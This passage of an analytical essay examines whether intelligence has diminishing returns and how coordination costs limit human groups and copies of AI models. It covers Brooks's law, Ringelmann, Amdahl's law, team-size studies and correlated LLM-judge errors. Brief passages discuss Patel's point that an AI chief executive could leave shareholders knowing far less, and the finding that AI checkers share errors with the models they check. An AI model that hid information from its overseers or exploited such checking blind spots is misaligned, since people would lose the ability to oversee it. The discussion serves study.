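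The size of the human brain is weak evidence of where the benefits of intelligence would end. Natural selection stops enlarging an organ when the benefits of further growth no longer exceed the drawbacks, and those benefits may still be large. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. A cleverer hunter might also feed the whole group but bear the drawbacks of a larger brain alone. An AI company pays for chips and electricity instead, and it can keep adding them as long as the extra work is worth more than they cost.

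Comparisons between species give weak evidence that the returns can be high. Sotala cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If each small gain in ability required an exponential increase in hardware, a fourfold increase could not have made so much difference. But size was probably not the main cause, because selection can change brain size quickly and would have produced human-level minds sooner if size were enough. Elephants also have about 267 billion neurons, three times as many as people. And people inherit the knowledge of earlier generations through language, so a comparison with chimpanzees exaggerates what one larger brain could do alone.

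### Chollet's conjecture

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, expects a ceiling for a different reason. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, called for a definition of intelligence that would let machines be compared with people. He sees intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into skills it can use in new situations. In posts from March 2026 quoted by Noahpinion, he called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes little difference.

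In the same posts, Chollet wrote that clever people have not quite reached this bound. He expects machines to be faster and have better memory, but says that people can get most of those benefits from external tools.

Nobody has measured how far people are from the bound. Even if they are close to it, a limit on efficiency does not limit total output. A power station that turns 60% of its fuel's energy into electricity can't improve its efficiency by more than two-thirds, but its owner can build ten more stations. Similarly, an AI that learned no more efficiently than a person could still study far more material, and its owner could run as many instances as they could afford.

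External tools are also a poor substitute for some abilities. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, notes that a notebook can hold 500 variables, but its reader can still think about only a few at a time. Towell's example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Thousands of parts of a protein can affect one another at once, and biologists had notebooks and supercomputers for decades without solving the problem of predicting its shape.

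Smith had suggested something like Chollet's conjecture a year earlier. Smith wrote that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but merely smart when he talks about where to have lunch, and that perhaps nobody could be much better at choosing lunch. Smith thinks the conjecture may be true but still expects AI to raise productivity greatly, for three reasons. Companies can build more AI, which they can't do with people. AI could also learn the many small tricks that factory workers use but can't explain, such as those used to make the German company Zeiss's mirrors for chip factories. And it might exploit regularities too complicated for anyone to state as a theory, which Smith calls "cloud laws".

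DeepMind's hurricane model may already use regularities of this kind. Brian McNoldy, the hurricane researcher who compiled the 2025 figures, told KJZZ that he didn't know why it gets the right answers.

### Mathematics and cheap checking

Mathematics is the field where AI has most clearly passed what experts thought possible. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a related result. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, concerns the zeros of a function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that mathematicians had solved with AI since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

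Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Tao had suggested 2050 only 35 days earlier. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

The proof counts against the idea that people are near the limit of what minds can do in mathematics. Alpöge chose the general approach, but wrote that Claude far outpaced him towards the end. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof. Chollet could reply that Claude succeeded through speed and broad knowledge, and that its conversion ratio may be no better than a person's. That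 would defend the conjecture, but make it irrelevant to how much AI can achieve. People may also have been able to solve the problem without AI. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready.

Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, the program that checked OpenAI's matrix results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians had verified every step with several checking programs by the next day. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI had also put its September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about fluid flow, into Lean. When checking takes so little effort, a model can make a huge number of wrong attempts without much loss.

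Most sciences have no such checker. Suppose an attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and a fraction p of attempts succeed. A success then costs (a + c)/p on average. If each attempt costs $10, the results are as follows:

| Change | Cost per success if a check costs $1 | Cost per success if a check costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None; one attempt in 10,000 succeeds | $110,000 | $100 million |
| Attempts become ten times cheaper | $20,000 | $100 million |
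| One attempt in 100 succeeds | $1,100 | $1 million |

Cheaper thinking helps greatly when a computer can check the answer, but hardly at all when each check requires an expensive experiment. Better judgement about what to try helps in both cases, but saves far more money when experiments are expensive. Greater intelligence could therefore matter more in biology than in mathematics.

The difficulty is acquiring that judgement. Reinforcement learning works by checking a model's attempts, and a million checks at $10,000 each would cost $10 billion. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI says this ability might not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming, so an AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could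 be right, since nobody can test two plans on the same wedding.

Clifford Sosin, another writer whom Smith quotes in Noahpinion, argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones. That is a limit, but people may be able to learn much more from the known facts than they have so far. DeepMind trained its weather model on decades of archived records, so the training didn't have to wait for new storms. Researchers in other fields with large archives of measurements could make similar gains before anyone runs a new experiment. A new kind of drug has no such archive, and a developer who wants to know its effects after ten years of use may have to wait ten years.

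## Why human groups lose efficiency as they grow

A developer that can't make one AI instance think better can still run more instances. How much the extra instances achieve depends partly on coordination overhead, which is the effort a group spends dividing and combining work, communicating, waiting for each other's work, and repairing duplicated work. Most of the evidence comes from human groups, which usually produce more in total as they grow, but less per member. Software may not have some of the causes of this decline, so it matters how much each cause contributes.

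### Communication and newcomers

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) drew on his experience of developing OS/360, an operating system for IBM's computers. He objected to planning projects in "man-months" because the unit implies that ten people can do in one month what one person does in ten. That is true of picking cotton, where workers don't need to communicate. But if every member of a group of n must coordinate separately with every other, the group has n(n − 1)/2 channels of communication, so five people have 10 channels and 50 people have 1,225. If each channel took both people an hour a week, each person would spend four hours a week communicating in the group of five and 49 hours in the group of 50, more than a normal working week.

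Newcomers also take up other people's time. In Brooks's example, three programmers have four months for a job that should take 12 person-months, but the first quarter takes them two months. Nine person-months of work remain, so the three would finish a month late. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, so only the other two do planned work. At the end of the third month, the five trained people have seven person-months of work left and one month to do it.

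At that rate they would finish after 4.4 months instead of five. But they must also divide the job into five parts instead of three, which wastes some finished work, and testing takes longer. Brooks judged that the five would finish no sooner than the original three. He called the general rule Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

Brooks did not measure the losses in this example. The five people would finish as late as the original three only if redividing the work and testing added three person-months to the remaining seven. If they added just one, the newcomers would save nearly two weeks. Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. Newcomers who join near the start of a long project also have more time to make up for the time spent training them.

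Some figures from IBM suggest that communication slows programmers down. Joel Aron, a manager there, studied nine large systems. Programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions a year on systems that needed very few interactions, and 1,500 on systems that needed many. But the systems that needed many were probably harder to write anyway. Large programs are harder even for one person. In another study that Brooks cites, a single programmer took less than a quarter as long to write a program half the size. So some of the inefficiency that managers blame on large teams comes from the size of the task.

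An inefficient large team can still be the better choice. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, with more than 1,000 people at the peak. Brooks imagined replacing them with ten programmers, each seven times as productive, and assumed that easier communication would make the team another seven times as productive. They would still have needed ten years, and by then the product might have been obsolete.

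### Effort and timing

Groups lose efficiency even at tasks that need almost no communication. In the 1880s, the French agricultural engineer Ringelmann measured how hard men could push or pull a load. According to the usual summary of his results, one man pulled with an average force of 63 kilograms, three with 160 and eight with 248, so eight men together pulled about as hard as four would have if each had matched the man working alone.

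The psychologist Ivan Steiner noticed that the lost force was proportional to the number of pairs in the group, which is also Brooks's formula for channels. The table shows this for Ringelmann's groups and for a 1974 repetition of the experiment.

| Experiment | Group size | Share of members' separate strength | Loss, in men | Pairs | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringelmann | 2 | 93% | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 |
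| Ringelmann | 3 | 85% | 0.45 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Ringelmann | 8 | 49% | 4.08 | 28 | 0.15 |
| 1974 | 2 | 91% | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 1974 | 3 | 82% | 0.54 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 1974 | 6 | 78% | 1.32 | 15 | 0.09 |

A later experiment did not reproduce Ringelmann's pattern, which, if it continued, would mean that a ninth man made the whole group weaker. In *The Ringelmann Effect* (1974), Ingham, Levinger and colleagues tested 17 groups of six students, using a frame with footrests and a taut rope so that nobody slipped or had to hold up the rope's weight. Efficiency fell when a second and a third student joined, then almost levelled off.

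The researchers next separated lost effort from bad timing. They blindfolded 36 other students and told them they would pull alone and in groups. Each student stood at the front of the rope. The assistants behind him swayed it by an inch or two and made sounds of exertion, but did not pull. Nobody else's timing could affect the result, so any loss had to come from the student's own effort. Students pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they believed they had one partner, 85% with two and 86% with five.

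In groups of six, reduced effort caused a loss of about 14% and all causes together caused a loss of 22%, so effort explains roughly two-thirds of the total. The split is approximate because the two experiments used different students and slightly different procedures. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) pointed out another problem, that students who pulled alone may have tried harder because the others were watching. Kravitz and Martin found Ringelmann's original article and reported in *Ringelmann rediscovered* (1986) that he had mainly blamed coordination.

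Latané and his co-authors kept the audience constant by having students shout while wearing blindfolds and headphones. A student who wrongly believed that five others were shouting with him produced 74% of his solo sound pressure. In real groups of six, each person produced an average of 36%. Lower effort accounts for 26 of the 64 lost percentage points, and the other 38 come from poor coordination, partly because sound waves from different people cancel out. The proportions differ from those for rope-pulling, so we can't infer from either experiment how the loss would divide in an office.

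Latané and colleagues called the drop in effort "social loafing". They suggested that people try less when nobody can tell who contributed what, and that measuring and rewarding each person's output would help. But shared work doesn't always reduce effort. In 1963, cows on Israel's collective farms gave 21% more milk than cows in the rest of the country.

Groups can also do badly at mental work. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared people brainstorming together with the same number of people thinking separately and then pooling their ideas. Those who worked separately did better in 18 of them. In one early experiment, they produced nearly twice as many different ideas. A likely reason is that only one member of a group can talk at a time, while the others wait and perhaps forget what they meant to say.

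### Waiting for serial work

Amdahl's law, which earlier sections applied to processors and laboratory work, describes how much this kind of waiting slows work down. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, used the idea to argue against building computers from many processors. Housekeeping, such as managing data, made up about 40% of the instructions computers executed, and it seemed that these had to be done one after another. He thought engineers might cut that share by half but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. On these estimates, a computer with many processors could work at most five to seven times as fast as a computer with one.

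Amdahl's article contains no equation, but a later formula gives the speedup as 1/(s + (1 − s)/N), where s is the serial share of the job and N is the number of workers. Suppose a report takes one person 100 hours, ten of which are a final edit that only one person can do. If sixteen people split the other 90 hours of work equally, that part takes 5.6 hours and the whole report takes 15.6. The group is then 6.4 times as fast as one person. Even a much larger group would be less than ten times as fast, because the edit alone takes ten hours.

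Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. At Sandia National Laboratories, a computer with 1,024 processors ran three physics programs whose serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200. When the researchers enlarged the problems to suit the machine, they got speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. In Gustafson's version, a group of N workers that spends a fraction s of its time on serial work does s + (1 − s)N times as much as one worker could in that time. A group of 16 that spends a tenth of its time on serial work therefore does 14.5 times as much.

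The formula that applies depends on the goal. A laboratory that wants to test more drugs can assign each new employee another drug to test, as in Gustafson's version. If it wants the result for one drug sooner, the steps that must be done in order limit how much time extra employees can save, as Amdahl described.

In both formulas, extra workers never reduce output. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, describes an extension in which they can:

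relative output = N/(1 + s(N − 1) + kN(N − 1)).

Here k is the cost of mutual adjustment between pairs of workers. In a computer, it arises when processors keep copies of the same data, as in an online booking system, and have to update them whenever one copy changes. If k is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. Otherwise output peaks at √((1 − s)/k) workers and then falls. With s = 0.1 and k = 0.001, for example, the peak comes at 30 workers:

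| Workers | Output by Amdahl's law | Output with mutual adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.9 |

A thousand workers would achieve less than one working alone. If adjustment took a hundredth of the effort, the peak would move to 300 workers, but the maximum output would rise only from 6.3 to 9.4, because everyone would still have to wait for the serial tenth of the work.

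Gunther compares the last term to Brooks's law, since both depend on the number of pairs. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) extends the same curve to groups of robots. Engineers can estimate s and k by fitting the formula to measurements of a real system. For people, the formula is only an analogy, and a pessimistic one, because it assumes that everyone has to adjust to everyone else. Companies avoid much of this adjustment by dividing people into departments with managers.

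### Layers of management

Suppose each manager supervises ten people. A firm with 10,000 workers then needs 1,111 managers in four layers, and a firm with a million workers needs 111,111 in six. Both have one manager for every nine workers, so managers' salaries don't explain why firms stop growing.

Williamson (1967) attributed the limit on firm size to loss of control in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. Managers have limited attention, and messages change as they pass between layers, so each layer carries out only part of what the layer above intended. If each layer carries out nine-tenths, workers in the smaller firm, four layers below the top manager, produce 66% of what the top manager intends. Workers in the larger firm, six layers below, produce 53%. Multiplying the staff by 100 still multiplies total output by 81. But if wages and salaries cost 60% of what perfectly directed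 workers would earn for the firm, the smaller firm makes a profit and the larger one makes a loss.

The nine-tenths figure is invented, and whether there is a limit depends on how managers supervise. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) showed that loss of control across extra layers of management may limit a firm's size if employees can tell when their manager is checking on them, but not if they can't.

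Specialisation gives firms a reason to accept some of these losses. Adam Smith argued in the eighteenth century that the size of the market limits how far workers can specialise. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1992) argues that the limit is more often the cost of coordinating specialists and the amount of general knowledge. To illustrate, suppose each member of a team of n produces √n units through specialisation but loses cn units to coordination. If c is 0.1, output per member is highest in a team of 25, at 2.5 units after the loss. If c falls to 0.05, it is highest in a team of 100, at 5 units. Reducing coordination losses can therefore make larger and more specialised teams worthwhile, as well as saving time in existing ones.

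In a model published in 2000, the economist Luis Garicano explained hierarchy as a way to economise on expert knowledge. Ordinary workers solve common problems and pass the hard ones up to someone who knows more. Suppose each worker meets ten problems a day and can solve nine, and an expert needs half an hour to solve the tenth. An expert with an eight-hour day can then support 16 workers. If the workers learn to solve half of the problems they used to pass on, the same expert can support 32. Once the expert is fully occupied, adding workers without more training or more experts leaves more problems waiting to be solved.

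### Team size in science

Team size seems to affect the kind of work people do as well as the amount. *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed citations among 65 million papers, patents and software products. A work counted as disruptive if later works cited it without citing its sources, as though it had replaced them. If later works cited both, it counted as developing existing ideas. Teams of three or fewer more often produced disruptive work. Small teams also drew more on old and unpopular ideas, while large teams more often developed recent, prominent ones.

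This is weak evidence that large teams are inefficient. Citations do not measure how much a team accomplished per member, and small teams may choose different questions. Three people could not have built a large particle accelerator, however original they were. Large and small teams also depend on each other. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) compares large teams to established companies that buy start-ups and develop their ideas. If team size causes the pattern, a field that gains researchers would do better to add small teams as well as enlarge its big projects.

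### The dispute over open-source software

Open-source software allows a more direct test of productivity, because public records show who changed each file and when. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, found that output grew faster than team size. Their subtitle, "1 + 1 = 2.5", implies that doubling a team multiplies its output by 2.5. That is an exponent of about 1.3, where 1 would mean no gain or loss per person. (Forecasts of AI research use a similar exponent, λ.)

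Two years later, Ingo Scholtes and colleagues, also at ETH Zurich, found the opposite. In 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers, output per developer fell as teams grew. According to *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), their work points to growing coordination overhead as one cause.

Maillart and Sornette replied in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) that the two groups had studied different projects. Most of the projects in the 2014 study had fewer than 50 contributors, while all those in the 2016 study had more. Gut and Goldman tested this explanation in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) by applying each method to both sets of projects. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than team size.

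| Method | Projects from 2014 study | Projects from 2016 study |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 study's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| 2016 study's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The choice of method mattered more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. The 2014 method ignored periods in which the link between team size and output was statistically weak, so it tended to leave out periods when extra people had made little difference. The 2016 method included each project's first days on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Founders may upload code they wrote earlier during those days, which makes very small teams look extraordinarily productive.

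With both biases reduced, output grew faster than team size in 85% of all the projects by the first method and in 37% by the second. Part of the remaining gap may come from how each study measured team size. The 2014 study measured output over five days and counted the people who contributed during those days. In a busy week, more people contribute and each may do more, so output can grow faster than the headcount even if a larger team makes nobody more productive. The 2016 study measured output over seven days but counted everyone who had contributed in the past 295 days. That count includes people who have left, so some teams look larger and less productive than they are.

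Other research that Gut and Goldman review suggests that size itself also matters. One study found slight gains in output per person for teams of fewer than 20 and losses for larger ones. It also found lower productivity where programmers more often changed someone else's code, which may happen more in large teams. Another study covered only teams of fewer than 20 and found gains that began to shrink above ten members. Teams did best if a few people wrote most of the code and the rest made occasional contributions. Brooks had recommended something similar, a "surgical team" in which one chief programmer writes the code and the others assist. But a study of commercial projects mostly found no clear gains or losses from scale.

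The evidence is therefore too inconsistent to give a single exponent for software teams. It does suggest that some teams can grow without losing much output per person, because adding the first few members often seems to lower it only slightly or even raise it.

### How organisations grow anyway

Firms and sciences have grown far beyond the size at which everyone could talk to everyone else, mainly by arranging work so that most people don't need to. If 50 people form ten teams of five, each team has 10 internal channels and the ten team leaders have another 45 among themselves. That makes 145 channels, compared with 1,225 if all 50 people talked to each other.

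Dividing a group into teams works only if most of the necessary conversations happen within teams. David Parnas, a computer scientist, proposed a modular design in which programmers see only the details of their own part of a program and an exact description of how it connects to the other parts. Brooks thought this was good design but dangerous to rely on, because the descriptions are never perfect and people who can't see one another's work can't notice the mistakes. Modular design also requires someone to choose good boundaries between the parts before the work starts, which is difficult on a project unlike any before it.

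Standards also reduce the need for coordination between organisations. A firm that makes bolts to a published size doesn't have to contact the firm that makes the nuts, or even know that it exists. Once an industry has adopted a standard, a thousand more firms can use it without negotiating with the existing ones. Changing the standard later is harder, because all the firms must change together.

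Prices let firms coordinate without a common plan. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less of it without hearing about the flood. *The Logic of Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1988) recounts the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of the size of firms, which is that a firm should organise work itself only while that costs less than using the market. An economy can therefore keep growing after its individual firms have stopped. But buyers and sellers have to agree on what they are trading, which is hard if the product is an unfinished idea.

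Written knowledge lets people use one another's work without meeting. A proof takes up no more of its author's time if a million people read it than if one does, but each reader must spend time reading it. OS/360's managers gave every programmer a copy of the project's documents, and within six months each copy was about five feet thick. The daily changes averaged 150 pages, so filing them in 100 copies meant handling 15,000 pages a day. The project switched to microfiche, which saved a million dollars and made the filing easier, but the programmers still had to read the changes. Scientists keep up by reading only a small part of what others publish, and sometimes repeat work already in print.

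## Which coordination costs identical copies avoid

Copies of one AI model would avoid some of the coordination problems that slow human groups, because they start with the same knowledge and usually the same aims. But they would still have to share their findings and wait for each other's results, and they would tend to make the same mistakes.

| Cost in human groups | Among copies | What remains |
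|---|---|---|
| Training newcomers | Shrinks greatly | Dividing the work again when copies join |
| Conflicting interests | Shrinks greatly | Copies with different instructions or experience |
| Differences of language | Shrinks greatly | Misunderstandings when copies know different facts |
| Slow communication | Shrinks in part | Time and computation for writing and reading |
| Serial dependence | Stays | Waiting for earlier steps |
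| Limited context | Stays | Each copy can consider only so much text at once |
| Lossy summaries | Stays or grows | More copies produce more text to summarise |
| Duplicated thinking | Grows | Copies tend to have the same ideas |

### Training, interests and language

In Brooks's example of a late software project, two new programmers needed a month of training, which took one of the three original programmers away from the work. Copies of an experienced instance could start at once. Nine person-months of work remained after the second month, so five workers would need 1.8 months and finish just before the four-month deadline. But Brooks also counted the effort of dividing the job again and doing extra tests. If that added three person-months, the five would need 2.4 months and miss the deadline.

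Employers could also copy workers who already know how to work together. *The Age of Em*, by the economist Hanson (2016), describes an economy in which brain emulations, or "ems", do most jobs. Employers train one em and copy it many times, and they usually copy whole teams. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects something similar of AI companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*. A company could copy a small team that had succeeded once and put the copies to work on a thousand projects. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay was roughly right.

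Conflicting interests are a problem even for groups with a common goal. Sotala cites the economist Mancur Olson, who showed in 1965 that members of a large group gain by leaving the work to others. Engineers might build minds with no self-interest, and copies of such a mind would cooperate without rewards or punishments.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) takes this idea furthest. It describes superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. The group saves an emulation when it is rested and its loyalty is well tested, makes a copy for each short job, and deletes the copy before its values can change. Shulman thought that having every copy work at its best might multiply output severalfold on tasks of less than about an hour. His talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of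 brain emulations or artificial intelligence* extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

Deleting a copy also deletes what it has learned. Hanson still expects short-lived copies to do most of the work done by brain emulations, because they cut costs by a factor of two or three. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he replies that minds with the same values can still coordinate badly. For example, two drivers who both want to avoid a collision may swerve to the same side. Copies that adapt to different jobs may also develop different values, and finding and correcting the differences could be expensive. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains that Shulman expects, without shared values.

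Drift is easier to manage in current language models, because an instance's weights don't change while it works and its owner can undo any drift by clearing the text it has read. But copies can still have opposed aims if their instructions differ, as when one negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller. Patel notes that copying could also make the conflict between shareholders and those who run their company worse. If copies of an AI chief executive replaced all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, the managers would no longer work against one another, but shareholders would know far less than the AI running the company.

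People can misunderstand one another when they attach different meanings to the same words. Sotala expects less of this among copies, since their concepts are nearly the same. A copy can still mislead another by leaving out a fact the other has not seen.

When coordination takes less effort, organisations may do more of it. Hanson expects em firms to be larger than human ones and to put more effort into coordination. In the earlier example based on Becker and Murphy's model, halving the effort of coordinating with each colleague made the best team four times as large, so each member put twice as much effort into coordination in total.

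### Communication and waiting

If 100 instances each write a 1,000-token report and read all the others, each reads 99,000 tokens and the group reads 9.9 million. With 1,000 instances, each reads about a million tokens and the group about a billion. Total reading therefore grows with the number of pairs of instances, as Brooks's channels of communication do.

Large groups of copies would have to summarise information, because a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. Patel imagines a "mega-Sundar", a central AI named after Google's chief executive, that learns from everything its copies see. Suppose 200,000 copies each write 10,000 tokens a day, or two billion altogether. An AI that could consider a million tokens at once could take in only one two-thousandth of that at a time. The copies could keep complete records for it to search, but it would need some indication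 of where to look. Williamson's loss of control between layers of management could therefore affect copies too, even if they all wanted the same thing.

Like people, copies have to wait when steps must be done in order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) describes this waiting as one of two limits on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. The other is coordination, including the need for plans that don't duplicate one another. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, expects shared weights and machine-readable records to raise that number greatly when AI takes over from people. But he thinks this gain would happen only once, and a fast-growing population of copies could then reach a limit again.

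### Joining copies into one mind

Some of these costs would disappear if the copies worked as one mind instead of as a team. Sotala mentions a proposal to connect minds so closely that they exchange thoughts directly and more or less become one. Patel expects AI copies to share their internal states instead of writing to one another, with almost no miscommunication.

A model's internal state can hold far more information than a word. If the model picks each token from a list of about 130,000, a token carries at most 17 bits. A state made up of 7,000 numbers of 16 bits each can carry up to 112,000 bits. Much of the state may be useless to the recipient, but it could include things that the text leaves out, such as options the model nearly chose. Identical copies are well suited to exchanging states because a model with different weights could not use the numbers without translation.

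Combining two states is harder than copying one. A model's working memory of each token depends on the text before it, so if an owner simply put the memories of two instances side by side, neither half would reflect the other. Combining what the copies have learned in their weights is also unreliable, as the two-weight example in an earlier section showed. Hanson adds that a single mind that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

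A joined mind would also have to move its thoughts between chips continually. In Erdil's calculation, spreading an older model over more than 26 chips slowed it down, because the chips had to combine their results for every token. Copies that write to one another once an hour avoid this delay. Patel also suggests that some form of words may be worth keeping even where direct exchange is possible, because having to be brief forces the sender to work out what matters.

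Joining copies would therefore make the most sense for problems whose parts all affect one another, such as predicting a protein's shape. The owner would in effect be running one larger model instead of more copies, so the returns would be those of making a single model larger.

### Shared mistakes

A joined mind has only one opinion, but a team of copies may not have many more. If a hundred people estimate a quantity and their errors are independent, many of the errors cancel out in the average. Errors that everyone shares do not cancel. For n judges whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between pairs, the variance of the average error is

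σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

With m independent judges, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the copies' judgments have a correlation of ρ, any number of copies counts as at most 1/ρ independent judges. At a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten, and 100 copies count as about nine. At 0.5, the limit is two.

The formula applies when several judges answer the same question. A hundred copies that translate a hundred different documents still do a hundred translators' work. But they may all make the same kind of error, and a copy that checks a translation may miss errors made by another copy. Suppose each copy gets 10% of cases wrong. The translator and the checker would both be wrong in 1% of cases if their errors were independent, and in 5.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

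Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors of nine models from seven developers were. The models classified 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent voters of the same accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

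The task may explain part of this, since people often disagree about such sentences and the majority may be wrong. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on a test with a fixed answer key, where the models picked the better of two answers. Asking the models to reason step by step also raised the correlation slightly.

Other studies of AI judges found similar numbers. *RoPoLL* (2026) had 13 judges rate chatbot answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) gave 32 models the same kinds of language tasks that Kohli used.

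| Study | Judges | Mean correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *RoPoLL* | 13 | 0.49 to 0.71 | 1.9 to 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | 0.43 to 0.49 (implied) | 2.2 to 2.0 |

Li and colleagues also used the models to estimate how people's answers would split. All 32 models together did about as well as a sample of two to four people.

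Human errors are correlated too. Kohli estimated that ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters on these tasks, which implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. That comparison favours people because the annotators' majority defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

The judges in these studies were mostly different models, and copies of one model should be more alike. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a smaller gap, with 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. Kohli's main test also turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so a second copy of any judge would almost always have repeated the first. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to repeated judgments by one model and warns against counting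 all agreement as a fault. A model that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one always agrees with itself, so the analysis has to treat correct and wrong answers separately.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. A model used as a judge also overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it shared the mistake.

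### A thousand agents that agreed

Copies can become even more alike when they see one another's answers. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave groups of agents running on the same model a choice between two meaningless options. Each agent began with a random choice. One agent at a time then saw a list of the others' choices and chose again. Nobody told the agents to agree, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. In the largest run, 1,000 copies of GPT-4 Turbo all ended up with the same option.

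For nearly every model, a single formula described the chance that an agent chose the first option:

P = ½(1 + tanh(βm)).

Here m is the first option's lead, as a share of the group, and β is what the researchers call the majority force. If 60% of the group favours the first option, m is 0.2. An agent then chooses that option 55% of the time if β is 0.5, about 60% if β is 1, and 77% if β is 3. A small majority therefore fades when β is below 1 and grows when β is above 1. Full agreement requires a stronger force, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

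For most models, β fell as the group grew, so each had a group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The more capable models generally had higher limits, though all these models are now old.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces the limit to context, specifically how well agents read a long list. The agents recognised a three-to-one majority at every group size, but noticed a slight majority less reliably as the list grew. But De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference in simple counting tasks across list lengths, so the cause may be how the models use the list rather than whether they can count it.

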